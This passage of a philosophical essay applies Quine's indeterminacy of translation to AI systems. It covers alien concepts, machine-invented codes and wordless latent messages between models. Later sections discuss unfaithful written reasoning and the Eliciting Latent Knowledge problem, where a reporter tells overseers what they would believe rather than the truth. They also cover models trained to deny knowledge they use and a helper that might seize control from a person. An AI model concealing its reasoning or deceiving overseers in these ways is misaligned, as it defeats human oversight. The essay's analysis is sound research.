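Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model needs less than this, and that its output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states, because the output depends on a language that already exists. On Gareth Evans's theory, one of the two Grindrod applies, a model can use a name that others have established, such as "Peano", but it can't be one of the people whose own dealings with Peano keep the name referring to him.

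If either account is right, a chat system's "rabbit" refers to whatever ours does, so Quine's problem about rabbit parts and rabbit stages applies to it too. The argument depends on people having used "rabbit" for centuries, so it applies only to words and not to the numbers that a network computes to produce them, which nobody has ever used.

### Postage stamps

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, also credit models with some meaning, but they think reference matters less than most people suppose. A country could issue postage stamps that were made of clear glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" lies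 mainly in its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver", which philosophers call its conceptual role. Reference is an optional part of that role, and some words, such as "justice", don't seem to refer to an object.

Text is good evidence of conceptual roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They think a model that has learned how stamps, letters and delivery are related has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp". To find out how much, researchers have to study how the model's internal states relate to one another, because they can't determine it from the model's training data or design.

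Meaning then comes in degrees, which seems right for people. They meant something by "water" long before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the discovery added to what they meant. If a word's meaning is its role, it is easy to credit a model with meaning something by "stamp". But the model's meaning differs from ours wherever the word's connections differ, and nobody has compared them all, so it is hard to credit the model with meaning exactly what we do.

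### Wolves and snow

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use Quine's "gavagai" example to argue that conversing with someone doesn't give you their concepts. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton could both talk about "motion" while trying to explain quite different things. A young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into two glasses will say that the taller glass has more, because she doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume. Rane and colleagues therefore think that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can give the systems human values.

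One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained it on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, and it then called a husky in snow a wolf. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, uses the same example and concludes that such a system faces Quine's inscrutability of reference.

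This is a different problem from Quine's. A photograph of a wolf on grass would show what the classifier was responding to, and enough photographs like it would correct the mistake. But any photograph of a rabbit also shows its present stage, so no photograph can distinguish the two. In another of Demichelis's examples, which looks more like Quine's, an image generator asked for a dumbbell added a human arm because people were holding the dumbbells in its training photographs. Its "dumbbell" seems to have covered both the dumbbell and the arm, but pictures of dumbbells on the floor could correct that too.

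Quine supports only part of Rane and colleagues' argument. They can cite him against the assumption that shared words guarantee shared concepts. But they propose to ground mutual understanding in a shared conceptual structure, and Quine denied that there was any fact about a speaker's concepts beyond what the speaker was disposed to say and do, so anyone who accepts their proposal has to side with his critics.

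### Factors and maps

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider machines that use categories humans don't have. They call meanings based on such categories "alien content".

Suppose people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, crime statistics, traffic data and much else. The system singles out one factor as crucial and identifies some instances of it, including several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody had noticed, in which case we would only need a name for it. But it might be a cause that fits none of our categories, so we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for. We would still know that the system was dividing things into those that have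 the factor and those that don't, so its output would work like one of our predicates.

A map-making system might not give us even that much help. If it were free to redesign its own methods, it might adopt projections that seem less and less natural to us, mix distances with times and political relations, and use symbols whose meanings all depend on one another. Eventually we might not recognise the result as a map.

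According to Cappelen and Dever, an AI system's English output may not have its ordinary English meaning. A system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be using those words to express contents of its own. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might mean something by its sentences that can't be true or false, such as a complicated constraint on probabilities. Cappelen and Dever describe their discussion as exploratory, and the data-mining and map-making systems they discuss are imaginary.

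### Where the machine's meanings come from

A machine's words might also get their meanings in an unfamiliar way, which Cappelen and Dever call alien metasemantics. They point out that a name's history determines what it refers to only because of how people use names. If we instead applied names to whoever best fitted our beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. The meanings of a machine's words might depend on something else. GPT-3 learned from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, so perhaps what it means by "snow is white" depends on how the archive extracts and stores text.

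If some AI meanings could have no human equivalent, it is hard to see which claims about meaning could be ruled out. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who insists that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that rocks have no beliefs or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this by comparing meaning to a recession. Creatures without money or jobs could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts, since haircuts have nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, whatever gives a machine's words their meanings must be able to serve the purposes that meanings serve, such as helping us judge whether the machine is acting sensibly.

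The suggestion about Common Crawl hasn't passed this test, because Cappelen and Dever don't explain how accepting it would help anyone understand GPT-3 better. The ordinary assumption that GPT-3's word "snow" refers to snow at least helps explain how people can learn about snow by reading what it writes.

### Why radical translation might fail

A follower of Quine or Davidson could object that nobody needs to worry about alien content, because radical translation will always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this.

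The method may find no human equivalent. We might recognise that a system was sorting objects intelligently, yet find that none of our categories matched its sorting. Davidson doubted that we could make sense of a wholly untranslatable language, but lacking an equivalent for a single category is a much smaller gap.

For a computer program, though, some description always picks out the right things. We could define the crucial factor as whatever scores above a certain threshold in a calculation, and then write out the calculation. This might fill a library without helping us understand why people are dying. Whether the system has alien content therefore depends on whether such a description expresses what the system means or only identifies the things it applies to. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take a milder view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They allow that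 a long, awkward description may exist for any machine concept, but compare relying on one to describing a house each time because we have no word for it.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that a model has room for distinctions we can't describe. We could in principle number all the finite descriptions in a language, but an idealised continuous space of internal states can be divided in more ways than there are whole numbers, so most of these divisions have no description. Most possible positions of a ball on a table have no description either, so the argument can't show that a model uses any of the divisions we can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments could show this.

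They also separate finding a state from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a state, predict when it will be active, and change the model's behaviour by altering it, yet be unable to explain what it represents. This would be the best possible evidence of alien content, but a state with a human description that nobody had thought of yet would look the same. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers the optimistic conjecture that few or no untranslatable concepts are vital to what networks do, and says that the attempt to understand networks from the inside depends on this.

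Cappelen and Dever's other reason, which they consider more important, is that radical translation requires a certain kind of speaker. Davidson's interpreter has to find beliefs, and Lewis's has to find desires as well. A data-mining system may have nothing like a desire and only something distantly like a belief, so the interpreter can't begin. This argument is weaker against Quine, whose linguist needs only assent and dissent, which a chat system can supply but a map-making system can't.

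Several philosophers would say that some current systems have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories, language agents have both. These agents use a language model to act on plans and observations recorded in English. Cappelen and Dever now seem to agree, at least about ChatGPT. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes a 2025 book in which they defend the "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT can know, believe and desire things. If so, their earlier reason applies mainly to systems that don't converse. If a system's plans are in English and guide its actions as they appear to, there is also less reason to think that its beliefs are alien.

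### Bridging

If we can't translate a machine's output, we might still find something in our own language that corresponds to it well enough. Cappelen and Dever call this bridging. Their simplest example is "ouch", which expresses pain without describing it. No statement has the same meaning, because "ouch" can't be true or false. But "I am in pain" is appropriate on the same occasions, so a listener who only understood statements could use that sentence to decide when to fetch a bandage.

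Translation always loses something. For example, "ouch" and "I am in pain" aren't interchangeable, because "If I am in pain, call a doctor" makes sense and "If ouch, call a doctor" doesn't. A translation can also be partial, as when a description of a painting captures some of what it shows.

To choose a bridge between a machine's output and human language, we need to know what the output is for. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that helps guide the world economy and whose outputs mean probability distributions over sets of strategies in certain games. A finance minister might read one output as advice to raise interest rates. Since people built the system to guide the economy, she could check whether the economy did well when she followed such advice. But the same output might correspond equally well to a warning about inflation, and the system's purpose might not favour either reading.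 Quine would see nothing new in this. Someone who builds a bridge no longer claims that the two sides mean the same, so she needn't suppose that only one bridge is correct.

For an extraterrestrial sender, she would also have to guess the purpose.

### Integration

The alternative, which Cappelen and Dever call integration, is to adopt the machine's term. For example, if the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects its mysterious factor, we could introduce the word "gloobish" for things that have that factor.

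An easy way to define "gloobish" is to stipulate that it means "has whatever feature the system is detecting when the light flashes". Anyone can use the word at once, but the definition teaches us very little. Similarly, we could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and we would be no closer to reading Homer. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the system only helping to attach the word to it. Suppose that engineers later rewire the light to respond to anything heavier than a kilogram. Bricks would then become gloobish under the easy definition, but not if the word means the feature itself.

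People already use "elm" in this second way when they rely on experts, much as language models may rely on us for "Peano". Cappelen and Dever have two worries about relying on a machine. Deferring to someone may involve respecting their knowledge, and a machine may have none. And even if deference gives words their meanings within human languages, it may not carry a meaning from a machine's language into ours.

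The worry about respect may not be serious. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen gave the name "X-rays" to whatever was making a screen in his laboratory glow, and he could do this without deferring to the screen. But his method worked because one kind of thing caused the glow. If the data-mining system's light responds to a jumble of conditions that have nothing in common by our standards, "gloobish" has nothing so definite to refer to.

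In chess, people have learned concepts from a real machine. As Hewitt and colleagues report, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns that human players didn't already use. They then taught some of these patterns to four grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles. However, the researchers had looked specifically for concepts they could teach, so we can't tell from their success how many others they couldn't have taught. Grandmasters also share a board, a set of rules and a goal with AlphaZero, which is more than we would share with the map-maker.

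Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. In one demonstration, they gave a language model a new word for what it counted as a good response, and people could then use the word in ordinary English requests. They recognise that a person can use such a word without understanding it. Someone who has only the easy definition of "gloobish" is in this position, although she can learn more by asking the model for examples and seeing what they have in common.

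### Codes that machines invent

AI systems sometimes develop codes of their own. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied pairs of programs that had learned to exchange lists of numbers while playing games. In one game, each program drove a car across a junction and could not see the other car. The messages might have given each car's position throughout or only signalled when it entered the junction, and nobody could tell which from the numbers alone.

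No one is bilingual in English and a code like this, so there were no translations to learn from. The researchers recorded people playing the same games. They then matched a program's message with the human phrase that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the speaker's situation. They worked out these beliefs from how likely a speaker was to send each message in each situation.

They illustrate the method with an example about shapes. Here is a version with a large triangle, a large hexagon and a small octagon, all equally likely. The program has a separate word for each shape, but the people say only "few" for the triangle and "many" for the other two. To translate the program's word for the hexagon, we compare what a listener would believe after each message:

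| Message | Triangle | Hexagon | Octagon | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's word for the hexagon | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| "many" | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.69 |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |

If *p* is the probability that the program's word gives to a shape and *q* is the probability that the human word gives to it, the mismatch is the sum over all the shapes of

*p* × log(*p*/*q*)

For "many", only the hexagon contributes, so the mismatch is log(1/½), or about 0.69. For "few", the mismatch is infinite because the word rules out the hexagon. So "many" is the better translation.

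Suppose the listener has to pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. After hearing "many", she has to guess. After hearing "few", she will think of the triangle and pull the correct lever, though for the wrong reason. A translator who cared only about behaviour would therefore choose "few". Andreas and colleagues preferred to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand what the programs were communicating. They also proved that if the average mismatch is at most *D*, and rewards range from 0 to 1, a rational listener loses on average at most √(2*D*) by using the translation. When *D* is 0.02, the limit is 0.2. In the shapes example, the limit is about 1.18, which is no guarantee because the listener can't lose more than 1 anyway.

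The method worked well in games about naming colours and identifying birds, but less well with the cars. The researchers tested whether a listener could use a translated message to choose which of two situations the speaker was in. A simulated human listener chose correctly 57 per cent of the time for the programs' messages, and a program chose correctly 61 per cent of the time for human messages. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and programs chose correctly 85 per cent of the time for each other's messages.

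This is close to what Quine's linguist does with "Gavagai", but with probabilities instead of yes and no, and it can't settle reference any better. It needs a shared scene, which the researchers had because they built the games and could list the possible situations. It always returns the closest human phrase, even if none is close. A large mismatch might indicate alien content, but it might only mean that the list of phrases was too short. In the shapes example, the people could have conveyed the hexagon perfectly by saying "many, large".

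### Messages without words

Today's AI agents are often language models that could write to each other in English, but some engineers avoid this because producing and reading text takes time and loses information. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) convert the numbers one model stored while processing text into a form another model can use. In early experiments, this was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text. Copies of one model can share such numbers directly, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), whereas different models generally need a conversion. In some systems, a model also reasons in steps that produce no words. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) explains that the results of these steps exist only as lists of numbers, with no corresponding text.

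Before trying to translate such a message, a researcher should check that the receiver uses its content. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested five combinations of communication method and question set by replacing each message with one about an unrelated question. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points, even in a case where communication had improved it by 15.44 points. The receiver benefited from the added connection, but hardly at all from what the other model had sent.

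Wu and colleagues then designed a system in which the content did matter. A small model answered 78 per cent of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly when it received messages from a larger model, 37 per cent without messages, and 36 per cent with messages meant for other questions. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise treats the presence of a message, its content and the identity of its sender as separate things to test.

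A message can pass these tests without anyone knowing what it means, but that doesn't show that its meaning has no human equivalent. The larger model in Wu and colleagues' system was drafting an answer to an ordinary question, so its message may well have an ordinary English translation.

People can read a model's reasoning without translation when the model writes it in English, but the written reasoning can leave things out. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used a hint to reach an answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In 2026, researchers used the Jacobian lens to detect a sum that a later Claude model was doing without writing it down.

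## Whether the choice between surviving translations matters

A translator who has run every test she can think of may still have several readings that fit the evidence. How much this should worry her depends on when, if ever, she would act differently under one reading than under another.

The rabbit and rabbit-stage readings of "gavagai" agree on every possible observation, as do any two readings that differ by a proxy function. A translator searching for food will therefore look in the same field whichever reading of "gavagai" they favour.

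Other readings agree only on what people have observed so far. Suppose the villagers use "tolu" for five kinds of mushroom, all brown, and eat all five. The word might mean "edible" or "brown". A poisonous brown mushroom would distinguish these readings, much as a large enough sum would distinguish plus from quus, but a hungry translator might eat the mushroom before asking anyone about it.

Readings can also fit everything a speaker does but differ on what she wants. Suppose a woman takes tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. She may want tea and be good at choosing it, want coffee and be bad at choosing it, or want nothing and take tea automatically. All three readings predict that she will take tea next time, but they differ on whether a friend who brings her tea has done her a favour.

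### The case for not caring

Quine was content to leave the rabbit readings unsettled. In "Ontological Relativity", he compared asking what a word refers to with asking where something is, a question that can be answered only relative to a coordinate system. Our own language serves as the coordinate system, and we take its words at face value.

Some philosophers take a similar attitude to much more than reference. Daniel Dennett held that a person has a belief or desire if we can reliably predict what she does by attributing it to her. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he accepted that two interpreters might attribute different beliefs to the same person with no deeper fact making one of them right. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that scientists who accept a theory need only believe what it implies about observable things. A translator who agreed with Dennett and van Fraassen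 would only require that her translation let her predict the speakers' behavior and get along with them.

Engineers often work this way. In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer observes someone's choices and infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Many reward functions can fit the same choices, but drivers who arrive sooner have no reason to care which one the computer found. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that language models trained on people's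 ratings can behave usefully even though the ratings only partly identify what the raters prefer.

Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when this attitude is reasonable. If we only want a machine to imitate someone, any inferred preferences that help it do so are good enough, but if we want to understand what she is after, we need to infer her actual preferences.

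Prediction can also depend on getting the preferences right. Rawat and Rust mention that Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its sales records contain little direct evidence of what people would buy under a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to predict the effects of taxing new cars less and petrol more. Two accounts of those preferences might fit every past sale and still give different predictions for the new taxes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive general limits on how well anyone can predict from an agent's past behaviour what it will do in a new setting. So a pragmatist who wants only prediction and control still has a reason to care about the choice between some of the surviving readings.

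### Any want fits any behaviour

The tea drinker's case illustrates a result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. If *π* is the complete rule for what she does in every situation, a reading fits whenever

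*p*(*R*) = *π*

Here are three readings that fit the tea drinker:

| Reading | Score for tea | Score for coffee | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher score |
| Wants coffee, chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower score |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the scores are |

We can make any other scores fit too, by combining them with the planner that ignores scores and takes tea.

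More observation would not show what a person wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her would not help either. If she says she prefers tea, someone who thinks she wants coffee can add that she is bad at choosing her words.

A friend who has to bring her a drink could toss a coin. If she scores one drink 1 and the other −1, the wrong drink is 2 points worse than the right one, so she loses 1 point on average when the friend tosses a coin. Under any other policy, she could lose more if her scores were the ones that policy serves worse. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this sort, due to Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017). Without any assumption about how rational someone is, a helper can't rule out causing a loss at least half as large as the largest possible.

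### Why the simplest reading can be wrong

Chomsky thought that linguists, like physicists, should choose the best theory that fits, and simplicity is usually a large part of what makes a theory best. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces everything the person does, so no reading can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. But adding a line or two to that program turns it into the reading on which she wants nothing, or the one on which she wants to do exactly what she does. The second reading fits the tea drinker well enough but implies that people want to lose their keys. These odd readings are therefore among the simplest.

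On a more reasonable reading, people want various things and make characteristic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this reading to be longer because it has to describe the mistakes exactly. For example, people will pay different amounts for the same goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

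This part of their argument is a conjecture, and not a very convincing one. A long reading could be the shortest way to specify someone's behaviour if the behaviour comes from her wants and her mistakes. A similar argument would cast doubt on physics. We could say that the universe began as a complete record of everything that would happen, and that its laws just read out the record. This account is only slightly longer than a description of the universe's history, but it hasn't persuaded physicists that simplicity is useless for discovering laws.

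Their argument about opposites is better. We can take the reasonable reading, reverse all the scores, and have the planner reverse them back before it chooses. The new reading predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only about two minus signs longer, but under it the person wants the opposite of everything we thought she wanted. Even that tiny difference in length depends on the programming language. So our confidence that people don't hate the things they pursue must rest on something besides simplicity.

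Armstrong and Mindermann think that inferring what people want from what they do requires "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as choosing sensibly. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization are good examples. They let us assume that a woman with two drinks in front of her will usually manage to take the one she wants, but they also allow for mistakes, so we don't have to conclude that everyone who misses a train meant to miss it.

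Examining how someone decides may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats it. She matches his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. Reading the procedure in her head could show us whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we knew which parts of it stand for each, so we would again be translating internal states.

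A helper who wrongly thinks the woman wants coffee but is bad at choosing it may bring her the wrong drink or, worse, decide that he should stop letting her choose. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot designed to serve an irrational person's preferences would have the same reason to take control away from that person.

### How much choices reveal

Many researchers avoid the problem of opposites by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors, but some ambiguity remains. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the choices of someone who fits a standard model of rational choice reveal her rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state she can be in. Suppose a commuter gets 10 points for reaching her office. We could instead say that she also gets 4 points for entering a park on the way and loses 4 for leaving it. If we ignore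 the effects of delay, each route to the office earns the same total under both descriptions, so we can't tell from her commute whether she likes entering the park. Skalse and Abate report that Haoyang Cao and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by combining evidence from several environments.

The assumption that people choose well is also false, and Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human choice will be free of error. Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model could cause large errors about what someone wants, but that these errors shrank as the model improved. If the model is right, people's mistakes can even help reveal what they want. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues' finding that modelling people's systematic irrationality can reveal more about their rewards than assuming they are perfectly rational.

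Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an observer can at least discover that someone is biased. In their model, a person learns which option is best by trying several, and the observer sees her choices but not their results. Suppose she eats at two restaurants that serve a good meal 80 and 40 per cent of the time, but she fails to notice half of the good meals. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a town whose restaurants serve good meals 40 and 20 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only where she eats can therefore do no better than guess whether she is biased.

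He may learn more by secretly arranging a long run of bad meals at her favourite restaurant. An unbiased person will stop going there, but a person with a strong confirmation bias will probably keep going, because she tends to remember a bad meal as good when she expected it to be good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can make this test as reliable as he likes if the diner's initial expectations are firm enough. But the test can't distinguish the woman who misses half of the good meals from an unbiased person, because both notice every bad meal.

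### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a similar problem in training an AI system to answer questions. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's locks and machinery. The system contains a predictor of what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow, so the owners choose actions for which the predicted video looks reassuring. But the video would also look reassuring if a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

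To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent what the thief did. The owners therefore train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions using the predictor's internal states. They want it to be what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in the vault, a direct translator would convert this into an answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" But the training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers accordingly.

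| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

The owners can train the reporter only on cases like those in the first two rows, where they know the right answer and the two reporters agree. If they included the last row, they would mark "Yes" as correct and teach the reporter to be a human simulator. Even one such mistake would favour the simulator.

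Simplicity may not help here either. A human simulator has to include a full account of how people draw conclusions from videos, while a direct translator needs only a rule for converting the predictor's states into human terms. If the account would fill 1,000 pages and the rule 100, the direct translator is simpler. But if a larger predictor represents the vault atom by atom, the rule might grow to 10,000 pages while the account stays the same length, and the human simulator would then be simpler.

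Christiano and colleagues consider many other remedies and find a way for each to fail. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label the videos correctly. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the most careful viewer possible, which would spot every trick a person could invent but miss one that relied on physics unknown to people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could pass this test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

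The diamond's owners don't need to settle what "diamond" refers to. A reporter that used the word for diamond stages would warn them of the theft just as well. Their problem resembles the one with the mushrooms, because someone could tell the two reporters apart by opening the vault and testing whatever was on the stand. But the reporters differ only in cases that people can't label correctly from the video, so collecting more videos of the usual sort won't help.

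### Training a model to report what it knows

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it states what the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes systematic mistakes that the system can learn, the system will score best by repeating them, so a fully capable system will end up telling the evaluator what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or one that imitates the evaluator.

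The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because it shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, not how likely it is. It also applies only to training that has no preference among systems that perform equally well. Researchers could try to avoid its conclusion by rewarding something besides performance, such as a feature of the system's internal states. In one respect, the real problem is harder. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them, but a translator can't take either assumption for granted.

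Researchers have made some progress with models whose knowledge they can check. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. The paper proposes training a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective way to uncover the secrets was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue.

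In the secret-knowledge experiments, the researchers could tell when a method had worked because they had planted the secrets themselves. They couldn't check a method this way on information that only the model contained. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to extract such information by training a model under several levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This may work, but the model might still learn to output what an extremely careful person would believe.

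### Which rivals Quine was talking about

Quine's thesis concerns readings that fit every possible observation equally well, as the rabbit readings do. A manual that led someone to eat a poisonous mushroom would conflict with something observable, and Quine would count it as wrong. Even if one correct manual translates a sentence as a truth and another translates it as a falsehood, no observation favours either, so it is hard to see how acting on one translation could lead to a bad surprise that acting on the other would have avoided.

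The tea drinker is a harder case for Quine. If her behavioural dispositions are the only facts that bear on what she wants, no fact makes the tea reading better than the coffee reading, and a friend who brings her coffee hasn't made a mistake about her. Few people could believe that, and Quine may not have had to. He was willing to suppose that really different mental states have different physical mechanisms, and a woman who wanted coffee but always reached for tea would presumably have some mechanism that a contented tea drinker lacked. In that case, the two readings are equivalent only as accounts of her behaviour, and examining her brain could in principle decide between them.

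Someone who acts on a translation can therefore be harmed by choosing the wrong reading when the alternatives agree only on what people have observed so far, or when they differ about what the speaker wants. She may also mistake a dangerous disagreement for a harmless one. A proxy function lets her prove that no observation will ever distinguish two readings, but she usually has no such proof. The translation of a Pirahã word as "one" seemed safe until researchers tested it by taking spools away from a set. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of readings of a tiny network that all passed the same tests, but an engineer who altered the network based on one of them might discover that it was wrong.

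The translator can partly protect herself by working out what she would do under each surviving reading, and using her remaining tests where those actions differ. If the readings differ only about what the speaker wants, no test of behaviour will be enough to choose between them, and she has to assume that the speaker chooses roughly as people do. This assumption is safe for a woman ordering tea, but a translator would need separate evidence for it if the speaker were an extraterrestrial or an AI system.
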